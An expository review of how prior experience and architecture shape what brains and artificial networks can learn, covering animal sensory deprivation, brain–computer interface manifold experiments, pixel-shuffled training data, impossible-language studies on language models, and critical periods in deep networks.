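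The balance can shift back later than researchers once thought. In *Correction of amblyopia in cats and mice after the critical period*, four cats had one eye closed for three weeks, until they were 51 days old. Covering the good eye at that age does very little to help. A drug then silenced the good eye completely for eight to ten days. Responses to the weak eye grew stronger, and after the drug wore off, V1 responded equally to both eyes for many weeks. The cortex had kept its capacity to respond to the weak eye, but ordinary experience couldn't restore the response.

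Distorted input can also change how much of V1 responds most to each orientation. *Development and Reorganization of Orientation Representation in the Cat Visual Cortex* describes kittens that wore goggles exposing them mainly to one orientation. Before wearing the goggles, the kittens already had an orientation map, in which roughly equal areas of V1 responded most to each orientation. After one week, the area that responded most to vertical edges had expanded greatly in kittens that had seen mostly vertical ones.

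### Sight restored late

Some children are born with cataracts, which cloud the lens so badly that they see little more than light and dark, and have surgery only years later. At first they can't connect what they see with what they feel. In 2011 Richard Held, Pawan Sinha and colleagues tested five newly sighted children and teenagers in India with toy blocks. The participants could match blocks by sight alone or by touch alone, but they did little better than chance at picking out by sight a block they had just felt. Those the researchers retested had improved a great deal, in one case within a week, because they had quickly learned to link two senses that already worked.

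Hearing also changes after sight is restored. *Anatomical and Functional Impacts of Congenital Bilateral Visual Deprivation* describes people who had surgery several years after birth. They quickly got better at pointing out where a single sound came from. But they found it harder than sighted people did to judge whether the second of three sounds was nearer to the first or the third, and they did worse at this after surgery than before.

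Other abilities don't fully return. People whose cataracts blocked their vision from birth later had trouble telling which way a cloud of dots was moving overall. Surprisingly, the problem was worse in people who had had cataracts in both eyes than in those who had had one in a single eye. In V1, a working eye takes over cortex that would have served a deprived one, but the areas that combine motion across a whole scene seem to benefit from at least one good eye early on. The damage occurred only when the deprivation came very early in life, so different visual abilities have different critical periods.

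Cats raised in complete darkness also recover some visual abilities much faster than others. *Documentation of the Development of Various Visuomotor Responses in Typically Reared Kittens* cites experiments in which cats that had spent at least four months in the dark could follow moving objects with their gaze within a day or so of leaving it, although they otherwise behaved as if blind. Their sharpness of vision took months to recover, and took longer in cats that had spent more time in the dark.

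### Sight that comes too early

Getting more data sooner can also do harm. Ferrets normally open their eyes 30 to 35 days after birth. Griswold and Van Hooser, in *Premature vision drives aberrant development of response properties in primary visual cortex*, opened one or both eyes of some ferrets at 25 days, when the retina is still producing its spontaneous waves. For two hours on each of four days, the researchers kept the animals awake in the laboratory so that they would look around. Control ferrets were handled the same way with their eyes still closed. The researchers recorded from V1 about a month later, when it should have been mature.

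| Property of V1 neurons | Eyes opened naturally | One eye opened early, neurons driven by that eye | Both eyes opened early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second while the screen was blank | 2.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Response to the slowest flicker, as a share of the strongest response | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Range of flicker rates that drove the neuron, in octaves | 4.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 |
| Sharpness of orientation tuning (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

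The neurons had become less selective for how fast a pattern changed, which the brain needs to judge speed. Their response to fine detail hardly changed, and their orientation tuning was slightly sharper than normal. In ferrets with one eye opened early, neurons driven by the other eye were also affected, firing 11.1 times a second with nothing on the screen, so the circuit as a whole had changed. Griswold and Van Hooser didn't test how well the animals saw motion. They point out that very premature babies often have trouble seeing motion later, even without brain damage, but many other aspects of premature birth could be responsible.

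These ferrets saw the edges and movement of an ordinary room roughly a week earlier than normal. What they learned depended on the state of their brains at the time, so the content of the data alone cannot explain it.

### Whether anyone has shuffled the input

Most of the distortions had something in common, which was that neighbouring points stayed neighbours.

| Distortion | Are neighbours still neighbours? | What adapted |
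|---|---|---|
| Rotated eyes in frogs | Yes | The indirect pathway, but not the direct one |
| Rotated eyes in cats | Yes | Little in V1, apart from some cells that project to the midbrain |
| Inverting goggles in adults | Yes | Movement, with the map in V1 unchanged |
| Light and dark reversed in adults | Yes | Very little in eight days |
| Prisms in young owls | Yes | The hearing map in the midbrain |
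| Ear moulds in adults | Only partly, because frequency patterns changed irregularly | A new set of cues, with the old set intact |

None of these experiments shuffled the input point by point, and no published experiment on an animal or a person appears to have done so. The nearest cases fall well short. In Sperry's frogs, chemistry sorted out the tangled fibres. The ear moulds changed what many frequency patterns indicated at once, but only about how high up a sound came from. In one experiment with owls, Knudsen's laboratory displaced the centre of the visual field differently from the edges, and each part of the hearing map adjusted to its own displacement. The owls therefore learned more than a single rule for the whole map, but the change in their input was still very far from a shuffle.

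The gap matters because a shuffle is much harder to undo than a prism's shift, which requires a learner to discover only one number. An image of only 1,000 points can be rearranged in 1,000 × 999 × 998 × … × 1 ways, a number with more than 2,500 digits, and finding the right arrangement takes about 8,500 yes-or-no answers.

A learner could in principle undo the shuffle if it stays the same from day to day. Neighbouring points in the scene still tend to brighten and darken together, wherever they land on the retina, so a learner that could compare every point with every other could work out which belong side by side. But neurons in V1 connect mostly to others nearby, so signals from two neighbouring points in the scene might not meet until much later in the visual pathway. It is unknown whether cortex could overcome this.

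Researchers could run the experiment using a headset with a camera and a screen. The headset would cut the image into four tiles and swap them, then move to sixteen tiles, then to hundreds, while researchers measured how long the wearer took to recognise objects at each stage. The owls suggest that small steps would help. Adults might still fail because of their age rather than the shuffling, so a convincing test would need young animals that had seen only shuffled images.

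## Brain–computer interfaces: which activity patterns cortex can learn

Neuroscientists have shuffled the link between a monkey's neurons and the movements they cause. This is similar to shuffling an animal's visual input point by point, which nobody has done, but it changes the brain's output instead. They use a brain–computer interface, which records activity from electrodes in the brain and converts it into, for example, the movement of a cursor on a screen. Nobody knows exactly how much each neuron contributes to an ordinary arm movement, but with an interface the experimenters choose the rule that converts activity into movement. They therefore know which patterns of activity would succeed and can see whether the animal learns to produce them.

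### From spikes to a moving cursor

In *Neural constraints on learning*, Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) recorded from the primary motor cortex, which helps control voluntary movement, in two adult rhesus monkeys. Every 45 milliseconds, a computer counted the spikes (brief electrical pulses from neurons) on each of 85 to 91 electrodes. An electrode can pick up more than one neuron, but it is simplest to think of each electrode as a single neuron. The monkeys' arms stayed almost still. To earn juice, a monkey had 7.5 seconds to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to one of eight targets around it.

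Each set of counts is a list of about 90 numbers, or a point in a space with 90 dimensions. The points don't fill this space, because neurons influence one another and share inputs. Two neurons driven by the same input, for instance, tend to rise and fall together. A statistical method called factor analysis finds the patterns that neurons share:

spike counts = average counts + Λ × factors + noise

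Each factor is a number measuring how strongly one shared pattern is present at that moment, and Λ is a table of how much each factor changes each neuron's count. The noise is separate for each neuron. Sadtler and colleagues used ten factors. All the patterns that ten factors can produce form a flat, ten-dimensional surface inside the 90-dimensional space. They call this surface the intrinsic manifold. The number of factors that best described the data ranged from 4 to 16 across days and averaged about ten. A richer task might have revealed more factors.

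The decoder, the rule that moves the cursor, has two terms:

velocity now = M₁ × velocity a moment ago + M₂ × spike counts now

M₁ keeps the motion smooth. M₂ is the product K × F, where F first estimates the ten factors from the roughly 90 counts, and K then converts the factors into horizontal and vertical speed. The researchers refitted this rule each day, and with it the monkeys hit nearly every target in about a second.

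The researchers then scrambled the rule in one of two places. A factor shuffle, which they call a within-manifold perturbation, changes M₂ to K × P × F, where P reorders the ten factors before K converts them into speed. A neuron shuffle, which they call an outside-manifold perturbation, changes M₂ to K × F × Q, where Q reorders the neurons' counts before F extracts factors from them.

### A toy case with three neurons

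An invented example shows why the position of the shuffle matters. Suppose there are only three neurons, and the numbers below are changes from their average firing rates. Because of how the neurons are connected, the change in neuron 3 is always twice the sum of the changes in neurons 1 and 2, so all normal activity lies on a plane. Patterns A and B in the table are on this plane, and every other normal pattern is a mixture of them. The amounts of A and B are the two factors.

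The cursor moves only left or right. At first its speed is 2 × neuron 1 − neuron 2 + 2 × neuron 3, which depends only on the amount of A.

| Pattern (neurons 1, 2, 3) | On the plane? | Speed at first | Speed after the factors swap | Speed after neurons 2 and 3 swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, −1, 2) | Yes | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| B (−1, 2, 2) | Yes | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| C (2, 2, −1) | No | 0 | 0 | 9 |

After the factors swap, the monkey can move the cursor by producing B where it used to produce A. Its brain already produces B, so the monkey only has to learn a new use for it. After neurons 2 and 3 swap, no mixture of A and B moves the cursor, nor does either pattern alone. The monkey needs a pattern like C, in which neuron 3 falls while the other two rise, and its neurons never do that.

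The actual neuron shuffles were less extreme. The researchers discarded any that would have made control nearly impossible, so normal activity still moved the cursor, though badly.

### One or two hours of practice

After a monkey had completed 250 to 400 trials with the original rule, the researchers shuffled the rule without warning and ran several hundred more trials. They scored learning as the share of lost performance that the monkey regained in its best block of 50 trials, so 0 meant no recovery and 1 meant full recovery. If the score used success rate alone, for example, a monkey that fell from 100% to 40% and then climbed to 85% would have regained 45 of the 60 lost points, a score of 0.75. The actual score also included the time taken to reach the target.

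| | Factor shuffle | Neuron shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions analysed (both monkeys) | 42 | 54 |
| Control of the cursor by the end | Proficient again | Still impaired in most sessions |
| When the original rule returned | Briefly worse than before | No worse than before |

Sadtler and colleagues found the difference in learning scores in each monkey separately. Chance alone would produce such a difference less than one time in a million in one animal and less than one time in a thousand in the other. The monkeys were briefly clumsy when the original rule returned, which is a standard sign of learning, just as the owls missed their targets after the prisms came off. This effect was statistically clear in only one monkey. Neither monkey got better at learning shuffled rules over weeks of testing.

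To keep the neuron shuffles from simply being harder, the researchers matched the two kinds of shuffle for how much they hurt performance at first, how far the new rule lay from the old one, and how much individual neurons would have to change their preferred direction of movement. There are also far more ways to reorder 90 neurons than ten factors, which could make the right answer harder to find. But the difference in learning remained when, for one monkey, the researchers shuffled the neurons in ten blocks, so that both kinds of shuffle had 3,628,800 possible orders.

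The monkeys did learn a few of the neuron shuffles easily. The researchers suggest that they had underestimated the number of dimensions, so the monkeys may already have been able to produce some of the patterns that looked new.

### Reusing old patterns

Learning a factor shuffle could still involve new patterns on the manifold. Suppose the monkey in the toy case normally produces A at full strength but B at only half strength. After the factors swap, half-strength B moves the cursor at 4.5 instead of 9. The monkey would do best to learn to produce B at full strength, a new pattern that still lies on the plane.

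The same group had expected something like this, which they call realignment. Matthew Golub, who worked on the follow-up, told Quanta Magazine (2018) that it was "the best strategy the animal could use". In 48 experiments with three monkeys, however, the overall set of patterns the animals produced hardly changed, but they used those patterns for different intended movements. To move the cursor up, for example, a monkey might now use a pattern that had once moved it left. This strategy, called reassociation, also predicted how fast the monkeys became. They improved a good deal, but stayed slower than they had been with the original rule and much slower than realignment would have allowed.

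The monkeys' learning fits reassociation better than partial realignment. Realigning about 15% of the way toward the best patterns would have produced the improvement they showed, but the patterns they used for each movement changed by much more than that, as reassociation predicts. The monkeys also did not produce more new patterns when they had more to gain from them. Some sessions showed slight signs of realignment, so a slower process may have been at work as well.

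Reassociation makes sense if the change happens upstream of motor cortex, an idea theorists call re-aiming. If the activity for reaching left moves the cursor up, the monkey can learn to intend a leftward reach whenever it wants the cursor to go up. The monkey then only has to adjust a few quantities, such as the direction and speed of an intended reach, instead of the strengths of trillions of synapses. In simulations of a randomly connected network, adjusting two such quantities was enough to solve factor shuffles but not neuron shuffles.

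Recordings from movement-planning areas fit this account. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, two monkeys moved a cursor to remembered targets in three-dimensional virtual reality. While they waited to move, with the target hidden, activity in these areas already reflected the command they had learned to use with the interface, so the correction began before they could see an error in the cursor's movement.

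### New patterns after a week

In the 2014 experiment, the monkeys were given a new shuffle almost every day, so they had little time to learn each one. Earlier work suggested that more time would help. In *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, monkeys used the same decoder and recorded neurons day after day. With a few weeks of practice, monkeys can learn even essentially random decoders.

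In 2019 Emily Oby and others in the group behind the cursor experiments gave monkeys several days to learn a rule that required activity patterns outside their existing repertoire. They trained the monkeys in graded steps, much as small shifts had helped adult owls. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* reports that the monkeys could control the cursor after about a week and that new activity patterns had appeared. Those patterns caused the improvement, because only the recorded activity moved the cursor.

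Steven Chase, one of the researchers, thinks that long practice builds new synaptic connections, which make the new patterns possible. This is an inference, since the electrodes recorded spikes, not synapses. But the experiment shows that the original manifold was not a permanent boundary. Aaron Batista, another member of the group, had described the 2014 result similarly to NICHD, the US health agency that helped fund it, saying that the brain "sets constraints on the speed with which we learn new things".

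### Running activity backwards

A monkey can also fail to produce a sequence in which every single pattern is familiar. During a movement, activity in motor cortex follows a characteristic path from one pattern to the next. A simple model of this is

rate of change of activity = A × activity + b

where A describes how the neurons drive one another and b is a constant. (This A is a table of connection strengths, not the toy pattern.) At every point in the space, the network pushes activity in a particular direction. To run the same path backwards at the same speed, activity would have to change by −(A × activity + b) instead. An input from elsewhere in the brain would have to supply the difference, which is −2 × (A × activity + b). It is like swimming up a river as fast as the river flows down. The swimmer has to go at twice the speed of the current, once to cancel it and once more to make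 progress.

*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity* (2025) used a brain–computer interface to test whether monkeys could break the natural time course of their motor-cortex activity and, in some tests, run it in reverse. The monkeys couldn't, although they had visual feedback showing them what to do and would be rewarded for succeeding, according to Pecchia in *The One-Way Paths of Neural Population Activity*. Byron Yu, one of the senior researchers, described the activity sequences as "obligatory on a one-to-two-hour timescale".

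This limit is tighter than the manifold, because the animals failed to produce familiar patterns in a new order. It also counts against the idea that motor cortex passively relays input from the rest of the brain, since a passive relay could produce a sequence in either direction. But the animals practiced for only an hour or two, and the neuron shuffles had also seemed unlearnable after that much practice. In a commentary on the study, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, Orsborn (2025) accordingly says that these time courses cannot change "rapidly". It is unknown whether a week of graded training could reverse them.

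### What kind of limit this is

The monkeys clearly failed to learn neuron shuffles partly because they had too little practice, since monkeys given a week did learn such patterns. But that doesn't explain why factor shuffles took only an hour or two to learn. Something about the monkeys' brains at the start of each session made factor shuffles much easier to learn than neuron shuffles.

The existing wiring is the most direct candidate explanation for why some patterns are hard to learn. Wärnberg and Kumar, at KTH in Stockholm, built a mathematical model in which a network can easily recombine its basic patterns, but adding a new one takes "a massive – if not complete – rewiring", as KTH's *Why the brain can only learn so much* reports. But "wiring" can mean the fixed plan of connections or their current strengths, and only the plan is architecture. The strengths partly reflect what the animal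 has already learned, and the two monkeys in the 2014 study were seven and eight years old and had been reaching and grasping all their lives.

Artificial networks show that earlier learning alone can produce limits of this sort. In *De novo motor learning creates structure in neural activity that shapes adaptation* (2024), Chang, Perich and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another, on different sets of movements. The activity patterns a network had acquired then affected how easily it adapted when conditions changed. The researchers know that this difference came from training, whereas nobody can check what a monkey's neural connections were like before it first used its arms.

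*Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* finds a similar contrast in a trained network, which made larger errors after an outside-manifold change than after a within-manifold one. This only loosely matches the monkey results, because the within-manifold change did not disrupt the network's performance even at first.

The learning rule may matter as well. A monkey sees the cursor miss, but it gets no information about which of its neurons should have fired more. In the model in *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour*, neuron shuffles fail because the network cannot learn the feedback connections that would turn an error on the screen into the right correction for each neuron. Graded training may have worked because its intermediate steps got around this problem. If so, the monkeys' connections could have supported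 the new patterns all along, but the monkeys lacked a usable training signal.

The cursor experiments are therefore strong evidence that a brain's present state limits what it can learn quickly, but weak evidence about the role of architecture. Built-in connections might still account for some of the ten dimensions, and the patterns learned after a week were only some of the possible ones. Researchers could test this by raising monkeys with very different experience of using their arms, then comparing their manifolds before any of them had used an interface. Differences that matched the animals' experience would suggest that earlier learning shaped the manifolds, while very similar manifolds would suggest that built-in connections did.

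Reassociation also bears on the generalisation question, because the monkeys could have controlled the cursor in several ways and settled on the one that reused their existing activity patterns. This inductive bias came from the state of their connections when the session began, much as a language model's pretrained weights influence what it learns from fine-tuning. If experience shaped the monkeys' repertoire, the result fits Pope's view that such biases come largely from earlier data, but we can't tell from the cursor experiments how much of the repertoire was there from birth.

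## Scrambled data given to artificial networks

One line of code can shuffle an artificial network's input point by point, which the animal experiments did not do. The experimenter picks one random rearrangement of the pixels and applies it to every training and test image. The shuffled images look like static to a person but contain all the original information. How well a network learns from them depends on its architecture, and a short proof shows that the shuffle makes no difference for the simplest architecture.

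### Why a fully connected network loses nothing

In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer receives every pixel, each through its own weight. The layer computes W × x, where x is the list of the image's pixel brightnesses and W is a table of weights with a row for each unit and a column for each pixel. Shuffling the pixels changes x to P × x, where P is a table representing the shuffle.

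1. Take two networks with identical later layers. Network A has first-layer weights W and sees shuffled images. Network B has weights W × P, which is W with its columns rearranged, and sees the originals. Because W × (P × x) = (W × P) × x, the two networks give the same answer for every image.
2. Equal answers produce equal errors. Gradient descent changes each first-layer weight in proportion to the error signal at its unit multiplied by the brightness of its pixel. Each weight in A has a counterpart in B with the same error signal and the same brightness, so both change by the same amount. B's weights therefore remain a rearranged copy of A's throughout training.
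3. If the starting weights come from independent draws from one distribution, W × P is exactly as probable a start as W. Over many random starts, shuffled and original images therefore produce the same spread of final accuracies.

For example, a unit with weights 0.1, 0.4 and −0.3 responds to three pixels of brightness 5, 0 and 2 with 0.5 + 0 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the shuffle changes the order to 2, 5, 0, a unit with weights −0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 also gives −0.1. A random draw is just as likely to produce this unit as the original one.

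*Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) uses a more general form of this argument. This form also covers Adam, a popular learning rule that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and requires independent starting weights only in the first layer.

### Why a convolutional network does worse

The first step of the proof fails for a convolutional network, the standard design for images before transformers. Each unit in its first layer takes input from only a small window, often three pixels by three, and units all over the image share one set of weights. Network B would need units that each take input from a different set of widely scattered pixels. A convolutional network can't have such units, so network A has no counterpart.

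In *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, Ivan (2019) trained both kinds of network on three sets of small images, with and without a fixed shuffle of the pixels.

| Accuracy on new images | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
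| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

The fully connected network behaved as the proof predicts. Its accuracy on individual classes still varied between runs, by almost seven percentage points for birds, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns averages over random initializations.

The photographs also show why immunity to shuffling isn't much of an advantage. The fully connected network does as well on shuffled photographs as on natural ones because it never benefits from the relationship between neighbouring pixels. The convolutional network is designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which adds about 30 percentage points to its score on natural photographs. Shuffling makes that assumption false, and the convolutional network then does slightly worse than the fully connected one.

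This difference lies in what the networks learn from limited data, not in what they can represent. Li and colleagues point out that a wide enough fully connected network can reproduce any convolutional one by setting unneeded weights to zero and making others equal, but ordinary training doesn't find those weights without far more data. They construct a task of determining whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. With standard gradient descent, the number of examples a fully connected network needs grows at least as fast as the square of the number of inputs. A convolutional network can learn the task from a fixed number of examples, however many inputs there are.

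In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had already shown that a network's capacity reveals little about how well it will do on new data. Convolutional networks memorised the labels of their training photographs perfectly even when every label was random, but these networks did no better than chance on new photographs.

The shuffle also has to be the same for every image. In *Position* (2025), a large convolutional network misread 1.6% of unshuffled handwritten digits and 4.6% when all the images were shuffled the same way. When each image had its own random shuffle, the network misread 43.7%, because there was no longer a fixed arrangement to learn.

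Ivan found that the convolutional network confused cats and dogs more than any other pair, and did best on ships and cars, whether or not the pixels were shuffled. Across the ten classes, its pattern of right and wrong answers on shuffled photographs had an average correlation of 0.87 with its pattern on natural ones. The data largely determined which classes the network confused, although the architecture strongly affected how many mistakes it made.

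### Transformers, patches and position codes

A transformer divides its input into tokens and combines information from them through an operation called attention. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so designers usually add a position code, a list of numbers that marks where each token came from. In many image models, these codes start as random numbers and change during training like other weights. The proof then applies to these models too. If the tokens of every image are shuffled in the same way, the network can learn the same codes in a different arrangement, and every arrangement of the random starting codes is equally likely.

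If every pixel is its own token, a transformer of this kind has no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) tested such models in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*. The single-pixel models did slightly better than models whose tokens were two-by-two blocks of pixels, scoring 86.4% against 83.7% on one set of small photographs, although the researchers had expected them to suffer. So a network can learn the layout of an image from data alone, though this design takes a lot of computation because it compares every pixel with every other.

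Practical image transformers save computation by using patches of 16 by 16 pixels as tokens. Rearranging whole patches is harmless if the position codes are learned, but moving pixels between patches is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues trained a standard model on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, after swapping the same randomly chosen pairs of pixels in every image.

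| Share of pixels moved | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82.8% |
| 40% | 80.5% |
| 80% | 77.5% |
| Nearly all | 57.6% |

Removing the position codes while leaving the pixels in place lowered accuracy by less than two points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the shuffle does so much damage because the model applies the same weights to every patch. In a natural image, the top left pixel of each patch has the same relation to the rest of its patch. After a shuffle, the pixels in each patch are jumbled differently, so weights that suit one patch don't suit the others.

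*MLP-Mixer* (2021) reports the same contrast in a network that splits images into patches but uses no attention. Reordering the patches and rearranging the pixels inside every patch in the same way had no effect. Shuffling pixels across the whole image reduced the network's accuracy by about 45%, compared with about 75% for a convolutional network.

Other parts of a design can make order matter again. *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) used Transformer-XL, which processes a long sequence in segments and carries memory from one segment to the next. Its accuracy on ImageNet depended on the order of the image patches. With a new random order for each batch of training images, it reached 39%, about 15 points below the worst fixed order tested.

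Networks can also learn to reverse a shuffle if they are trained with the original images as targets. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025), networks did this nearly as well when their spatial filters, the weights that combine neighbouring points, stayed at random values as when the filters were trained. This task is much easier than the one cortex would face, because an animal wearing a shuffling headset would have no originals to learn from.

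### Impossible languages

Most language models, unlike image transformers, have a mask that prevents each token from drawing on later ones, so the model has to predict every word from the words before it. Changing the word order therefore changes the information available for each prediction, and rearranging the position codes can't undo that.

If a scramble is reversible, a perfect predictor would do as well overall on scrambled English as on ordinary English. The probability of a sentence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on, and this product is the same in whatever order the tokens are taken. Any gap between a model's scores on the two therefore comes from the way the model learns.

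The linguist Noam Chomsky and others argued that language models reveal nothing about human language because they learn languages that are impossible for humans as easily as real ones. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of an English corpus. Some versions reversed sentences or shuffled their words, either at random or by a fixed rule for each sentence length. Others replaced verb endings with a marker placed four words after the verb, so that the grammar depended on counting.

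The researchers scored the models by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that a model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English gave the lowest perplexity throughout training. Random shuffles gave the highest, but they are irreversible, so even a perfect predictor would have scored poorly. Fixed shuffles gave the next highest and are better evidence of bias. Shuffles within small windows did less harm than shuffles across whole sentences. Reversal and counting rules made little difference. Models without position codes gave similar results.

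Kallini and colleagues attribute the pattern to information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to appear close together. English has high information locality, and shuffling words across the whole sentence destroys it.

Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the test in nine languages with six alterations each. The real language was easier to learn in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. But that total combines very different alterations. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages. Exchanging the first and third words of a sentence, which leaves nearly all of it intact, made learning slightly easier in seven. Ziv and colleagues also used a different tokenization and training schedule, and they acknowledge that such choices could affect the results. Their experiment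 is good evidence that GPT-2 has no general preference for human languages, but weaker evidence against a preference for locality.

The critics also dispute what a preference would mean. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the languages that are harder for models to learn are more complex or random, that models easily learn several other impossible languages, and that models need vastly more data than a child does. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that adults in a 2003 experiment learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. If so, ease of learning doesn't separate possible from impossible languages in people either. Futrell and Mahowald conclude that the biases needed for language can be soft and useful for many other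 things.

### Where the preference for nearby words comes from

A cleaner test uses invented languages that differ only in the distance between related symbols. In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) generated several independent streams of symbols and interleaved them, as if a transcript took one word in turn from each of several conversations. With nine streams, the eight symbols just before the current one don't help predict it. The control language contained the same streams one after another.

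GPT-2 models came within 1% of the best possible score on both kinds of language, but they took longer to learn the interleaved ones. The delay generally grew with the number of streams. So in these simple languages, the bias slowed learning but didn't limit what the models could eventually learn.

The delay disappeared in DeBERTa, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's bias comes from predicting left to right, but the two models also encode position differently, so the experiment can't confirm this. If they are right, the bias comes partly from the task that developers set and partly from the mask that enforces it, so it is hard to attribute to either data or architecture.

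Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, measured how much higher models' perplexity was on the original altered languages than on ordinary English. The gap was smaller for larger models.

| Alteration | GPT-2, about 0.1 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-numbered tokens first, then odd | +30% | +15% | +13% | +10% |
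| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | +58% | +37% | +22% | +17% |
| Random shuffle | +84% | +92% | +34% | +39% |

Earlier data may explain more of the improvement than model size does, though Jia and colleagues credit size. The Llama and Qwen models had learned from trillions of words of ordinary text before they saw any scrambled sentences, so they only had to learn the scramble. The smallest Qwen model does better than a Llama model six times its size, and the gap for fixed shuffles barely changes between the Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 7 billion weights. To separate the effects of earlier data and size, researchers would have to train large models on scrambled text from the start.

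Starting weights can shift the preference too. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a special initialisation makes natural language easier for a model to learn relative to scrambled versions. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (Kallini and Potts, 2025) proposes changing the architecture instead, for instance by weakening a model's nearly perfect memory for earlier words. *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages* (El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe, 2026) provides some support for this. Its small models were given a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first, and models with limited working memory generalised better to sentences whose grammatical links cross, as they do in Swiss German.

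### The same sentences in a different order

Even a preference that seems stable can depend on the order of the training data. The same team had trained three kinds of small network on 96 artificial languages that differed only in word order, such as whether the verb comes before its object. In *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026), they trained new networks on the same languages but showed them the shortest sentences first. Each stage included a few sentences from earlier stages to prevent forgetting.

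The researchers then checked whether the word orders that were easy under one schedule were also easy under the other. A correlation of 1 would mean that the schedule made no difference, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two sets of scores were unrelated. The correlation was 0.04 for LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads one word at a time) on short sentences, and 0.28 for transformers on long ones. Correlations were generally higher between networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

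Measuring these networks under only one schedule would not have isolated the bias of the architecture. The test used tiny networks and one simple schedule, but experiments on alignment properties could have the same problem, because developers also choose the order of the training data. The owls that learned a large shift in small steps and the ferrets whose eyes opened too early also suggest that the schedule of experience matters.

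### Building a bias in

The experiments described so far measure biases that networks happen to have, whereas Teney and colleagues built biases in by tuning the curves of the activation functions. They trained more than 6,000 models and found that tuning the curves to each of their seven datasets improved results on that dataset.

To check whether the tuned curves had captured only crude features of a text, such as how often each token occurs, the researchers tuned some control curves on sequences with the tokens in random order. Scrambling preserves those frequencies, but the control curves worked very poorly, so the useful curves must have captured something about the structure of the text.

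Another test measured how much of this help was present before training. The team froze almost the whole network at its random starting weights and trained only the parts that convert tokens to numbers and back. On mathematics questions, a standard model answered 22% correctly, while a model with tuned curves answered 40% correctly. When the whole network could learn, the scores were 86% and 87%. Full training can therefore remove most of the advantage that a built-in bias gives when learning is restricted.

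That finding does not hold everywhere, so it gives only limited support to the view that data dominates. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), an earlier paper from the group, found that in arithmetic and the manipulation of strings of characters, tuned curves improved generalisation in ways that extra data or a larger model did not.

### Critical periods in networks

Deep networks can have critical periods, as animals do. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained a convolutional network on photographs blurred much as a cataract would blur them, then switched to sharp photographs for long enough to train a new network fully. If the blur had lasted beyond an early stage of training, the network never reached normal accuracy.

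How well the networks recovered depended on the kind of deficit. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs recovered completely once the images were the right way up. Pure noise did less lasting harm than blur, apparently because a network learns nothing about images from noise, but learns from blurred photographs that images have no fine detail.

These networks had no biological clock, and the effect appeared even when the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, stayed constant. In *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023), Kleinman, Achille and Soatto later found critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, where the effect depended on the number of layers and the structure of the data. So a genetic timetable need not fully explain critical periods in animals. They could partly result from learning in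 stages, where later layers build on what earlier layers have already learned.

### Loss of plasticity

A network can also lose its ability to learn without any deficit in its input. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained one network on a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet photograph. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers.

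They saw a similar decline when they gave a fully connected network handwritten digits under one pixel shuffle after another. The proof shows that every shuffle is equally hard for a fresh network, so the later tasks were no harder than the first. But the network had changed. Its weights had grown large and were no longer independent random numbers, and many units had stopped responding to anything.

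Periodically resetting a small fraction of the least useful units preserved the ability to learn. Penalizing large weights also helped, but less. Researchers still use shuffles to study the problem. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), for example, varies the severity by shuffling a central square of each photograph that is 16, 24 or all 32 pixels wide.

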